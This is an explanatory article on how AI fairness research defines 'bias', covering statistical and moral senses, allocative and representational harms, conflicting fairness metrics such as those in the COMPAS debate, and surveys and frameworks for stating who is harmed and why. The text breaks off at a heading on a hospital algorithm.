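# Defining bias in AI fairness research: how a system causes harm, to whom, and why

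## What "bias" means and what a definition has to say

AI fairness research studies how computer systems that sort, score, rank or describe people can treat some of them unjustly, and what designers and regulators can do about it. The field grew quickly in the 2010s, as courts, employers and lenders began using machine learning, in which software derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Researchers describe much of this work as the study of "bias", such as racial bias in a risk score, gender bias in a translation program or popularity bias in a music service. The word is older than the field and already had several meanings. Danks and London (2017) complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that authors used it sometimes to describe and sometimes to criticize, which had confused the debate over when a biased system calls for a response.

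### Three uses of one word

In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in one direction. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) repeats the textbook definition, E[θ̂] − θ, which is the average value of the estimate θ̂ minus the true value θ. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is biased, while one that reads two kilograms too high or too low equally often is noisy but unbiased, because its errors cancel over many weighings. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) separate bias from random error in the same way in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

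The statistical sense of bias presupposes a standard, which someone has to choose. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car whose training data come only from Pittsburgh. The system may be an unbiased model of driving in Pittsburgh but a considerably biased model of driving in the United States. They therefore ask anyone who alleges bias to name the standard. Other people with the data can then check the allegation, which is the main strength of the statistical sense.

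The weakness of defining bias statistically is that a system can estimate its target correctly and still do harm. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a monograph on search engines and recommender systems, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) give the example of redlining, the American housing policies that kept Black families from buying homes in wealthier neighbourhoods. Partly because of redlining, a perfectly accurate survey of family wealth would show large racial gaps. A lending model that learned from the survey could be free of statistical bias and would still pass the old exclusion on to new applicants.

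A system can also be biased without missing any target. The international standard ISO/IEC 24027, which *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) quotes, defines bias as "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. In this neutral sense, a program that approves loans is biased by design. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a bank wants such a program so that it will treat applicants differently, and that rejecting people for low income is technically the same operation as rejecting them for their ethnicity. Only a moral judgement separates the two, and the standard's definition contains none. An auditor can use the neutral sense to record a difference without accusing anybody, but a finding of bias then gives the reader no reason to act.

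Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used "bias" to mean unfair treatment in their 1996 paper "Bias in Computer Systems", which fairness researchers still cite. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, takes from them the definition that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns someone an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". This definition requires both a loss and something wrong with the reason for it.

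Stinson, a philosopher, uses two cases of alphabetical sorting to show how much depends on the loss. In 2020–21, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes by surname. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet got theirs last. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. Stinson also once supervised a university mathematics exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet. About 80 of the students there had surnames beginning with Z, and all but one of those were Asian. But the hall had the same desks, lighting and paper as the others, and nobody lost anything. The sorting rule and the racial skew were alike in both cases, but only the first caused harm. A system's behaviour, meaning what it observably does before anyone judges it, is therefore not enough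 to determine whether it has harmed anyone.

The moral sense of "bias" is close to what people mean when they protest against a system. It is harder to use because a number alone can't show that a system is biased in this sense. Two researchers who agree on every measurement may still disagree about whether the system is biased, because they disagree about which grounds are reasonable.

### Keeping the fact apart from the judgement

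Ekstrand and colleagues propose using "bias" for a systematic departure of data, a measurement or a model from its intended ideal, without judging whether that departure is wrong, and "fairness" for whether a system treats people rightly by some moral, legal or ethical standard. Under these definitions, what Friedman and Nissenbaum called bias is a matter of fairness. A bias may be unfair in itself, cause unfairness later, or be harmless. Designers may also introduce one on purpose. Danks and London, for example, describe a health-care model whose developers train it on data that reflect the population as it ought to be, so that it does not prolong an unjust status quo.

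With this vocabulary, an engineer can report a gap and an ethicist can dispute its importance without either denying the other's findings. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) describes the usual approach, in which technical researchers either treat bias and discrimination as the same thing or measure bias without asking whether anyone suffers discrimination.

Even under this proposal, people outside the field will hear "biased" as an accusation, however an author defines it. It is also hard to keep the description of a bias separate from the moral judgement. Ekstrand and colleagues count as bias the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would be without illegitimate discrimination. Nobody can measure that difference before deciding which discrimination is illegitimate, so the choice of target already contains a moral judgement. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity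 and fairness* instead combines description and judgement, defining a bias as a direct causal effect of one variable on another, such as sex on salary, that is also unjustified.

Kinjal Dave of the research institute Data & Society objects to the word "bias" in any sense. The word comes from social psychology, where it describes how individuals perceive groups. Dave argues that it leads critics to treat an algorithm like a flawed person and to dwell on engineers' intentions, when the harm comes from institutions. Dave prefers "algorithmic racism" or "algorithmic sexism" where that is what people mean. This is a fair complaint about loose uses of "bias", but an author who alleges algorithmic racism still has to explain what the system does and whom it harms.

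### Harm by withholding and harm by depiction

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two ways a system can hurt people. Crawford presented the distinction to a large audience of machine-learning researchers that year in a keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", which Gizmodo covered.

An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities from a group. The two lost weeks of school in Toronto are an example. Some authors use "allocational" to mean much the same thing, and Ekstrand and colleagues use "distributional".

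A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group or fails to recognise it, whether or not its members lose anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to return something about an arrest record. This is objectionable even if nobody loses a job because of it. An employer who looks up an applicant may be put off by the results, in which case the depiction has also led to an allocative harm. Showing that this happens would require a study of employers, because the search results only establish how the system depicts people.

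Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, add two kinds of harm to this pair: quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some groups, and experiential harms, which concern how people feel. They cite an experiment with voice assistants that misheard Black users more often than white users. Afterward, the Black participants were more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem than the white participants.

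### Three measures on one table

To find out whether a group fares worse, researchers choose a measurable quantity to stand for bias, a step they call operationalisation. The usual quantities compare one group with another, and they can conflict. Suppose a tool reads job applications and marks some applicants "unsuitable". Those applicants are rejected, the rest get an interview, and we know how suitable each applicant really is.

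| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, interviewed | 60 | 45 |
| Suitable, rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 10 | 25 |
| Unsuitable, interviewed | 10 | 25 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Here it is 70% for both women and men. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. It is also 70% for both groups, with 60 + 10 correct decisions out of 100 for women and 45 + 25 out of 100 for men.

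The false positive rate is the share of people outside a class whom the system wrongly puts into it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, write it as P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), where Y is the truth and Ŷ is the system's prediction. Here the class is "unsuitable", and the tool puts 20 of the 80 suitable women (25%) and 5 of the 50 suitable men (10%) into it. A suitable woman is therefore two and a half times as likely as a suitable man to lose her interview through a mistake, even though the tool passes the other two tests.

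If the designers correct 12 of the 20 wrongful rejections of women, the false positive rate for women drops to 8 in 80, the same 10% as for men. But women's selection rate and accuracy both rise to 82%, while men's stay at 70%, so the correction equalises one measure and makes two others unequal.

The choice of measure depends on what one believes about the data. Ekstrand and colleagues explain that requiring equal selection rates fits the assumption that the groups are equally suited to the job, so any gap in the records results from discrimination. Comparing error rates assumes that the records are correct. If managers who underrated women decided who was "suitable", the figure of 80 is too low and every rate calculated from it is wrong.

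Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a protected group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the dominant group's. A lower rate does not prove unlawful discrimination. The employer may show a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff then has to show a less discriminatory way of achieving it. The invented tool would pass the four-fifths test despite its wrongful rejections of women, because it selects women and men at the same rate.

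The best-known real conflict of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Supporters of COMPAS could cite a different measure: defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Computer scientists then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool that satisfies this measure cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both groups.

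The reason is arithmetical. If the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, and the same share of its warnings is correct in each, then the group with the higher reoffending rate gets proportionally more warnings, and so more false ones. That group also has proportionally fewer non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate must be higher.

Agreeing on an error rate does not settle whether the errors cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that COMPAS's false positives seem unfair to Black defendants when a high score leads to prison, but would not seem unfair if it led to helpful services.

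### One sentence about a hiring tool

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed research on bias in language software in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom, and why. Answering "why" requires normative reasoning, an argument that a behaviour is wrong and not merely different or inaccurate. A full account also gives the mechanism, the steps by which data, design or use leads to the harm a person suffers.

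The sentence "this hiring tool is biased against women" could refer to several behaviours. It could mean the wrongful rejections in the table. It could also mean that fewer women see the vacancy. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found in 2019 that an advertisement for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although the advertiser had meant it to be neutral. They explained that other advertisers had outbid this one for women's attention. Or the tool might write a short profile of each candidate and make the women sound like assistants. Women lose an interview in the first case, never hear of a vacancy in the second, and are described in a demeaning way in the third. Changing the rejection threshold would help only with the first.

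The word "women" also doesn't identify who is harmed. It may mean suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, or women who never applied and have never heard of the tool. Both groups are stakeholders, a term that covers anyone a system affects. The category may also be too broad. Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out in 1989 that an employer can promote Black men and white women and still pass over Black women, and a comparison of all women with all men can miss this.

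People who agree on how a system behaves and whom it affects may still disagree about whether it is wrong, and why. Suppose the hiring tool has no access to applicants' sex but learns that a mathematics degree predicts success as a programmer, and so recommends fewer women. Some will find nothing wrong, because sex played no part in the decision. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann would answer that society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, so having the degree is part of what it is to be male, and the tool has used sex after all. Others may object whatever information the tool used, because they think employers ought to help undo past exclusion and this tool preserves it.

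A version of the sentence that people could argue about might be: "The tool mistakenly rejects a quarter of suitable women but only a tenth of suitable men. Those women lose interviews they should have had. This is wrong because an employer who claims to hire on ability owes equally able people the same chance." The employer can contest the figures, and a critic who thinks past exclusion has shaped who counts as suitable can contest the reason.

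## What surveys of bias research found

Published papers on bias rarely contain a sentence as specific as that one. The evidence comes from researchers who collected many papers and recorded the concerns behind each one and what its authors measured. The best-known survey of this kind, by Blodgett and colleagues, covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

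### Reading 146 papers

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP research, for papers on "bias" or "fairness" available before May 2020. They followed citations in both directions to catch papers that used other words, then checked the leading conferences in neighbouring fields and found no more. They kept only papers about social bias in systems that process written text and dropped those that use language software to measure prejudice in society, which left 146 papers. More than a third of these dealt with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Others covered translation, hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a text is.

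Blodgett and colleagues sorted each paper by its motivation, which was the stated problem, and by its technique, which was the proposed method for measuring or reducing bias. They started from the distinction between allocative and representational harm, separated stereotyping from other representational harms, and added "questionable correlations" for objections to a link between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group. A paper could fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than the 146 papers surveyed.

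| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with this technique |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harms | 30 | 4 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Representational harms: stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Representational harms: all others | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The count of 23 papers with vague or missing motivations is lenient because it leaves out ten entries to a competition on working out whom a pronoun refers to. Blodgett and colleagues thought it understandable that competition entries don't discuss motives. One of the 23 papers states that embeddings implicate NLP systems in "scaling up social injustice" without explaining what the injustice is or how the systems contribute to it.

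Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent moral concern in 32% of the 146 papers. The reasons these papers gave were often only about performance. In one translation paper, for example, the stated problem was that too many masculine or feminine forms in the training data led to identifiable errors. That is a good reason to fix a translation program, but it doesn't explain why the errors are unjust.

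### Worrying about jobs, measuring words

The first row of the table has the widest gap. Thirty papers raised allocative harms, such as lost jobs or loans, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. The appendix, which lists the papers by name, shows that only two of those four are among the 30, and the other two had vague motivations. Six of the 30 are surveys or frameworks, which need not propose a technique. Excluding those six and the two that did propose one leaves 22 papers that raised allocative harms but measured something else.

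Blodgett and colleagues use Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad's 2018 paper on sentiment analysis as an example of this. One harm that motivated the paper was a customer-support program answering an angry man before an equally angry woman. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested whether sentiment programs gave different scores to sentences about people from different groups. But in the customer-support case the woman is the one speaking or writing, and the test varied the person a sentence mentions. A program could therefore pass the test and still answer the man first.

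About one paper in six named an immediate representational harm alongside a more distant allocative one, usually the effect of stereotypes on software that filters job applications. Many of the researchers used this possible effect to justify studying stereotypes, even when they did not measure it. To establish it, they would have had to run an application filter before and after correcting the word associations and compare who got through. Without that comparison, readers know that the associations changed but not whether this affected who got jobs. The researchers also paid too little attention to the stereotypes themselves, treating them as warning signs of some other harm when they may be demeaning in themselves.

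Representational bias can lead to allocational bias, but a lending model that learns from family wealth can pass on the effects of redlining without depicting anyone. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias.

### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues' first recommendation is that researchers ground their work in scholarship outside NLP on how language relates to social hierarchies, the rankings of groups by status and power. Linguists have found that beliefs about a way of speaking often turn into beliefs about the people who speak that way. A researcher who knows this will ask whose English a program treats as standard, and why engineers call other varieties "noisy text" and try to normalise them. This scholarship also explains why representational harms matter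 in their own right, since labels and stereotypes help keep a group low in the hierarchy.

Another of their three requests is that researchers state what the harm is, who is harmed and why. They also ask researchers to state the values behind that judgement, even when those values seem obvious to the researchers themselves.

Their last recommendation is to study how people in affected communities use language and live with these systems, and to question who holds power over the technology. Researchers might ask how people find out that a system is judging them, or how it affects them when it works badly. Blodgett and colleagues object that most technical fixes leave the decisions with developers and assume the system should exist, even though people in the community may prefer that nobody build it.

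### Whether anyone followed the advice

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, searched ten years of papers from the ACL Anthology and three large AI conferences for mentions of AI or large language models together with "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". After screening 727 abstracts, they kept 189 papers, of which 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Of those 155, 61 gave examples instead, such as a language model that produces more text about clothing and cooking when the subject is a woman, and the other 94 gave only a metric.

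One such metric takes a stereotype score, ss, between 0 and 100 and computes min(ss, 100 − ss) / 0.5. A model with a stereotype score of 50 gets 100, the metric's "non-biased value", and a model with a score of 30 or 70 gets 60. The calculation is repeatable, but it doesn't show who is worse off when a model gets 60.

A metric is better described as an operationalisation of bias than as a definition, because it specifies which quantity to measure but not what that quantity is supposed to stand for. It is therefore reasonable to include papers that offer only a metric in the count of 155. Ghosh and Wilson were also generous to the 34 papers they credited with a definition. One of these divides the biases of automated evaluators into those that depend on the content of a text and those that do not, which sorts biases without explaining what a bias is. The number of papers that state how a system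 causes harm, to whom, and why is probably well below 34.

The survey by Blodgett and colleagues had more than 1,400 citations by then, and many papers in the collection cite it, mostly for its definitions of allocational and representational harm. Ghosh and Wilson found only three that refer to its advice when defining bias. One of these, on Icelandic language models, defines gender bias as the models' tendency "to generate or perpetuate gender stereotypes". This definition identifies a behaviour but doesn't state who it harms or how.

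The search method may make the field look worse than it is. Ghosh and Wilson acknowledge that they missed a study of how image generators depict South Asia, carried out with people from the region, because its title did not contain "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". A keyword search is most likely to miss researchers who describe a specific harm in their own words. The 82% therefore applies to researchers who use the standard vocabulary, and may not hold for others working on the problem.

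Two smaller surveys looked for explanations as well as definitions. Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025), in *Moving beyond harm*, randomly sampled 50 of 207 papers on discriminatory language systems in the ACL Anthology for 2022. Only 22 contained even one attempt to explain their moral claims. Even a remark that biases "promote structural discrimination" counted as an explanation, although its authors had not defined bias or said what the discrimination was.

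*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reviewed 20 papers from 2025 about language models that favour one culture or misjudge others. Five had no concrete definition of bias. Nine gave clear normative reasoning, and twelve identified the people directly affected only vaguely or not at all. Fourteen mentioned harms in general terms, but only seven gave specific examples. These counts are weak evidence on their own because the review was a course project in which one person chose and coded the papers.

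Bhandari's coding also shows how easily a finding can be mistaken for an argument. The review's example of clear normative reasoning is a sentence from a study of African traditional medicine. The study reports that medical language models keep defaulting to Western treatments and infers that biases remain in the training. A doctor could object that a model should recommend the treatments with the best evidence. To answer that objection, the study would have to show what patients lose when the model leaves out local remedies.

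These surveys counted different things, so their results should not be read as a trend. Blodgett and colleagues counted vague motivations, which they found in 16% of papers, while Ghosh and Wilson counted missing definitions, which are far more common. The surveys do show that the problem continued after 2020 and that different teams found it in different topics.

### What the vagueness costs

When researchers use one term for different things, their results can't be combined. Blodgett and colleagues found that NLP researchers had used "racial bias" for three different behaviours. Some embeddings place names common among African Americans near unpleasant words, some sentiment programs score sentences differently if they contain such names, and some toxicity detectors rate posts in African American English as more offensive than other posts. The first two behaviours put people mentioned in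 a text at risk, while the third puts the writers at risk. Fixing how a system treats names is therefore not evidence of progress on how it treats posts, although a paper on either fix would report a reduction in racial bias.

Even the direction of a bias can depend on how it is measured. Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, tested seven widely used embedding models against lists of words that people had labelled positive or negative. The main list contained 3,623 words. In most of the models, words for women were more closely associated with positive words than words for men were. Earlier researchers had reported bias against women because female names were closer to "homemaker" and male names to "computer programmer". Rozado concluded that concern about bias against women was perhaps overstated.

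Both sets of measurements can be right, because a stereotype of women as kind and unsuited to engineering would produce both. If the concern is that women lose engineering jobs, their association with pleasant words does nothing to reduce that harm. Rozado's test is more relevant to whether a system speaks ill of a group, and on that measure men fare worse. Running the tests on more models would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about which harm matters.

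When bias is defined vaguely, researchers can also choose which kind to study based on convenience. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson read, 151 dealt with gender, and 138 of those treated gender as binary. Researchers often explained that labelled data existed for men and women but not for other groups. Some presented gender as a stand-in for other kinds of bias and suggested that their methods would carry over. The calculations might, but people encounter caste prejudice or prejudice against stutterers in different situations from gender bias, and are harmed in different ways.

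The same survey found that 163 of the papers introduced a new benchmark or method for reducing bias, while only 20 explained how someone building a real product might use the findings. Ghosh and Wilson attribute this partly to page limits. Failing to state the harm would also make practical use harder to explain, since a developer needs to know which behaviour the method is meant to change and in which use.

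Methods for removing bias are usually called "debiasing". Ghosh and Wilson argue that researchers who regard all bias as bad are pursuing "an unachievable end". They use "bias" to mean any slant or opinion, and point out that designers' choices reflect their opinions at every stage. Some slants are also worth keeping, as when a program offers flu vaccinations to older people first because they are at greater risk.

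This argument depends on a very broad meaning of "bias". For Blodgett and colleagues, calling something bias already implies that it is harmful, so the two surveys with the strongest calls for definitions define the word differently. Nobody can remove every opinion from a model, but a team that has specified a harm can check whether it has reduced it. Ghosh and Wilson mention a Los Angeles County system that assessed how vulnerable homeless people were and rated white adults as more in need of permanent housing than Black or Latino adults. Deleting race from the data would not solve the problem, because race had already shaped the lives that applicants described. But the county could check whether equally vulnerable people had the same chance of getting a home. It would first have to decide what makes someone vulnerable, which people could debate openly.

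### Whether a definition needs a theory of society

Of the three recommendations, the one about social hierarchies is the most open to dispute, but part of it is a request for facts that a researcher of any political opinion can use. Blodgett and colleagues retell a story from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* about an Apple employee who was working on Siri's speech recognition for several varieties of English. When he asked about African American English, his boss answered that Apple products were for the premium market. An audit of the training data would not uncover that conversation, but it is part of how a product comes to fail to understand people.

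The recommendation also contains a moral position. Blodgett and colleagues write that some behaviours may be harmful because they maintain social hierarchies, and that technical remedies will be incomplete unless researchers "interrogate and dismantle" the conditions behind them. Someone who thinks fairness means applying the same rule to every individual could clearly state what the harm is, who it affects and why it is harmful, and still reject that position.

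Rozado had raised a related worry before the 2020 survey appeared. Of 28 papers on bias in word embeddings, 26 discussed gender, but none considered that men might be disadvantaged. Using the field's own methods, Rozado found negative associations with conservatives, middle- or working-class people, old people, Muslims, boys, and names popular among African Americans. Rozado suggested that the mostly liberal outlook of academics might explain why nobody had looked, but conceded that this was unproven and did not explain the neglect of Muslims. Much like Blodgett and colleagues, Rozado objected to the loose use of "bias", and proposed a more precise vocabulary and joint work between researchers who disagree.

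They differ on which associations should count as bias. A researcher who starts from social hierarchies has a reason to worry about the results for the old, the working class and Muslims, since these groups often have less power or standing. The result for conservatives is harder to fit into this theory. The theory makes the reasoning clearer because it gives a principle for distinguishing between negative associations. But its premises also settle a politically contested case, so a reader who doesn't accept them has no reason to accept the conclusion.

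Some critics on the left want more of this commitment. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), which concerns search engines and similar systems, calls applying the ideas of bias and fairness to political ideologies a glaring misapplication. It argues that unless researchers state their social goals, powerful companies will adopt the language of fairness and make it meaningless. It points to the little evidence that dominant search platforms have used fairness research meaningfully for social justice. That is consistent with the argument, but there could be a simpler explanation, such as that the methods are hard to apply.

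Letting the public or the people affected decide what is fair does not settle the question, because they can disagree too. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises researchers who use people's general perceptions of fairness to choose a metric, because this assumes that everyone has the same idea of fairness. It raises the possibility that the community most affected should have more say. In a study of 329 people, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that judgements about the fairness of algorithms were significantly related to political views. This finding doesn't show whose judgement is right, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone shares one theory of fairness.

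Schulz and colleagues answer that anyone who calls a practice unjust has to start from some value. They choose democracy, understood broadly as equal rights and equal opportunities to take part in society. They also think researchers should make injustice, rather than harm, their central idea, because something can harm people without wronging them, as a falling coconut does. They argue that Kenyan workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT at two dollars an hour may have been well paid by local standards, but that the arrangement was still unjust because it resulted from colonial exploitation.

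The example is useful because it involves stakeholders whom a test of the system's output would never cover. Changing the word to "injustice" helps less. An allocative harm is by definition an unfair withholding, so calling something an allocative harm is already a moral claim that needs an argument. Calling it an injustice needs one too, as Schulz and colleagues accept when they note that the definition of "injustice" is also disputed.

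The demand for explicit reasons therefore doesn't depend on the theory of hierarchy, which is one possible explanation of why a behaviour is wrong. The explanation someone accepts affects how they would test the customer-support queue. Someone who believes that equally urgent callers deserve equal treatment would object just as strongly if the program put men last, and would test for both. Someone who objects because institutions have long taken women's complaints less seriously would concentrate on women, and might look separately at Black women. A developer who reads only that the program is "biased" cannot tell which of these tests to run.

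## Frameworks for stating who is harmed and by what mechanism

Since the 1990s, researchers have published several frameworks that could help this developer choose a test. Some trace where a bias comes from, and others list the harms it can cause or the people it can affect. No single framework covers everything a claim of bias should contain, but together they cover nearly all of it.

### Where a bias comes from

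Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper defined bias as unfair discrimination and sorted biases by origin. A pre-existing bias comes from society and is older than the software, as when a lending program marks applicants down for living in a poor neighbourhood. A technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or from the way designers turn a task into calculations. Airline reservation systems ranked flights and showed them one screen at a time. Travel agents booked mostly from the first screen, so an airline whose flights usually appeared on the second lost business. An emergent bias appears only in use, when the users differ from the people the designers had in mind. A cash machine with written instructions has this problem if a bank installs it where many people cannot read.

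An investigator can use these categories to decide whether to look at the society, the design or the users, but they are too broad to help choose a fix. "Technical bias" covers both the size of a screen and the choice of training data, and building a machine learning system involves many more design decisions than building one that lists flights.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, went through those decisions in order and found six points at which harm can enter. Their 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, added a seventh, learning bias.

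| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but they describe a state of affairs that the system should not reproduce | Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and an image search for "CEO" could repeat that share |
| Representation bias | The training data contain too few examples of some people or things | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, came from the US and 2.1% from India, and a program trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India |
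| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in, or records groups differently | Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so arrests are a skewed measure of crime |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same measurement means different things | Levels of HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes, differ between ethnic groups and between the sexes |
| Learning bias | Choices about how the model learns widen a gap in performance | Shrinking a model to save memory can cost it most of its accuracy on rare cases |
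| Evaluation bias | The test data or the metric hide a failure | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard face collections, so software could fail on them and still score well |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something it was not built to do | Courts use scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

These distinctions are mainly useful for choosing a remedy. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose program misses more heart attacks in women than in men because the hospital's records include few women who had one. She adds more of these records and the program improves. Her colleague's program rates women as less suitable for jobs as laboratory technicians. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes, because his program learns from people's ratings of past candidates and the new ratings have the same slant as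 the old ones.

Suresh and Guttag explain the difference with a chain of functions. X is what the designers would ideally know about people, and Y is the outcome they would ideally predict. A sampling function s determines which people enter the data. The functions r and t turn X and Y into their recorded versions, X̂ and Ŷ. The program learns a rule f̂ that predicts Ŷ from X̂, and a function h combines that prediction with whatever else the user knows to produce a decision. Collecting more records changes only s. That was enough for the heart-attack program, whose problem was in s, but it would not fix the hiring program, because the problem there was in t, the step from a candidate's real ability to somebody's rating of it.

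Historical bias does not fit the chain as well. Suresh and Guttag place it in r and t, but they also define it as the bias that remains when measurement is perfect, and in that case r and t change nothing. Historical bias depends on a moral judgement about the world. Suresh and Guttag accept this in the case of the image search, where they want a range of people, including those the results affect, to decide whether showing 5% women would be harmful.

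### Which harm, and to whom

In 2023, Renee Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 computing papers and sorted the harms that other researchers had described. Besides allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms, they list interpersonal harms, such as a loss of privacy or control, and social-system harms, such as deeper inequality between the people institutions serve or damage to the environment. They also divide each kind further, so that a quality-of-service harm can be alienation, extra work or the loss of a benefit. Someone whose voice assistant keeps mishearing her might suffer all three if she feels that the product is not meant for her, has to repeat herself, and finally stops using it.

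The list is useful as a prompt, because a team that has thought only about lost jobs may notice that it has ignored privacy. But a category alone doesn't explain why a loss is unfair.

Ekstrand and colleagues also ask for whom a search engine or recommender should be fair, in what way, from what vantage point and over what period. On a food-delivery service, the diners are consumers and the restaurants are providers. The drivers are neither, but the recommendations can still leave some of them with fewer orders or more low-tip jobs. Search results may also be about people, whom Ekstrand and colleagues call subjects. They cite a search engine that displayed a row of "Famous Cherokee Indians", most of them celebrities with no documented Cherokee ancestry. The celebrities probably lost little, but the page harmed the Cherokee by misrepresenting them to everyone who saw it, even though the Cherokee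 had not made the content, searched for it or appeared in it.

The vantage point matters because a convenient measurement can miss the harm. Suppose a property website shows Black buyers homes in fewer neighbourhoods than it shows white buyers. Both groups may click equally often, since people can click only on what they see. A company that treats clicks as a measure of satisfaction would then find no problem.

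The period over which a ranking is judged matters because only one item can come first in each list. If two authors have written equally relevant articles, any single list puts one of them at a disadvantage, but a search engine can alternate their order over many searches. Alternating works less well for subjects, the people shown in the results. If a search for "CEO" alternates between a page of men and a mixed page, half the users still see only men.

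### Asking people which harms they expect

Suresh and Guttag's framework is about causes, and Shelby and colleagues' is about effects. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tried to connect the two by asking people which harms they would expect from which kinds of bias. They aimed to help developers think about harm before a design becomes expensive to change.

They chose two settings, hiring and disease diagnosis. With help from GPT-4, they picked four stakeholders in each: the person the system judges, the marginalised groups that person may belong to, the developer, and the organisation that uses the system. ChatGPT-4 then drafted short scenarios for five kinds of bias: representation, measurement, algorithmic (here meaning a model too simple for its task), evaluation and deployment. Two settings, four stakeholders and five biases make 40 combinations.

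The participants were 251 students from two European universities, most of them in computer science or related subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and Tantalaki and colleagues pooled its answers with the students'. For each combination, they reported every harm chosen by at least half of the respondents, or the most popular ones if none reached half. Each scenario had about 16 respondents.

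Respondents most often expected patients to suffer diminished health and well-being. The share ranged from 47% for deployment bias to 80% for algorithmic bias, and for evaluation bias this harm tied with lost opportunity. Respondents more often expected job applicants to lose opportunities, with 58% choosing this harm for representation bias and 72% for evaluation bias. When a diagnostic system relied on a poor stand-in measurement, 79% expected it to stereotype groups of patients, and 63% expected it to deny them the chance to define their own identity.

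Tantalaki and colleagues then tested whether the kind of bias affected the harms people chose. They ran eight chi-squared tests, one for each stakeholder in each setting, comparing the actual answers with those expected if the kind of bias had no effect. Only the result for groups of patients fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.001. Four more p-values fell between 0.07 and 0.10, and they counted these as tentative findings by setting their threshold at 0.10. Eight tests at that threshold would produce almost one false positive on average even if the kind of bias never mattered. The answers seem to depend more clearly on the setting, since respondents thought of health in the clinic and of opportunities in hiring.

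Even the stronger results show only what students expect to happen in hypothetical scenarios. The study also used just one story for each kind of bias in each setting, so respondents may have reacted to details of the story rather than to the bias. The list of harms caused some confusion too, and a few students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. In four of the five diagnosis scenarios, at least half of the respondents said that the bias would diminish the health and well-being of the hospital as an institution. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to the hospital's reputation, which suggests that respondents chose the closest available answer even when it didn't quite fit. ECHO is therefore better suited to identifying possible harms for a team to investigate than to establishing that a system causes them.

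### A complete claim: the hospital algorithm

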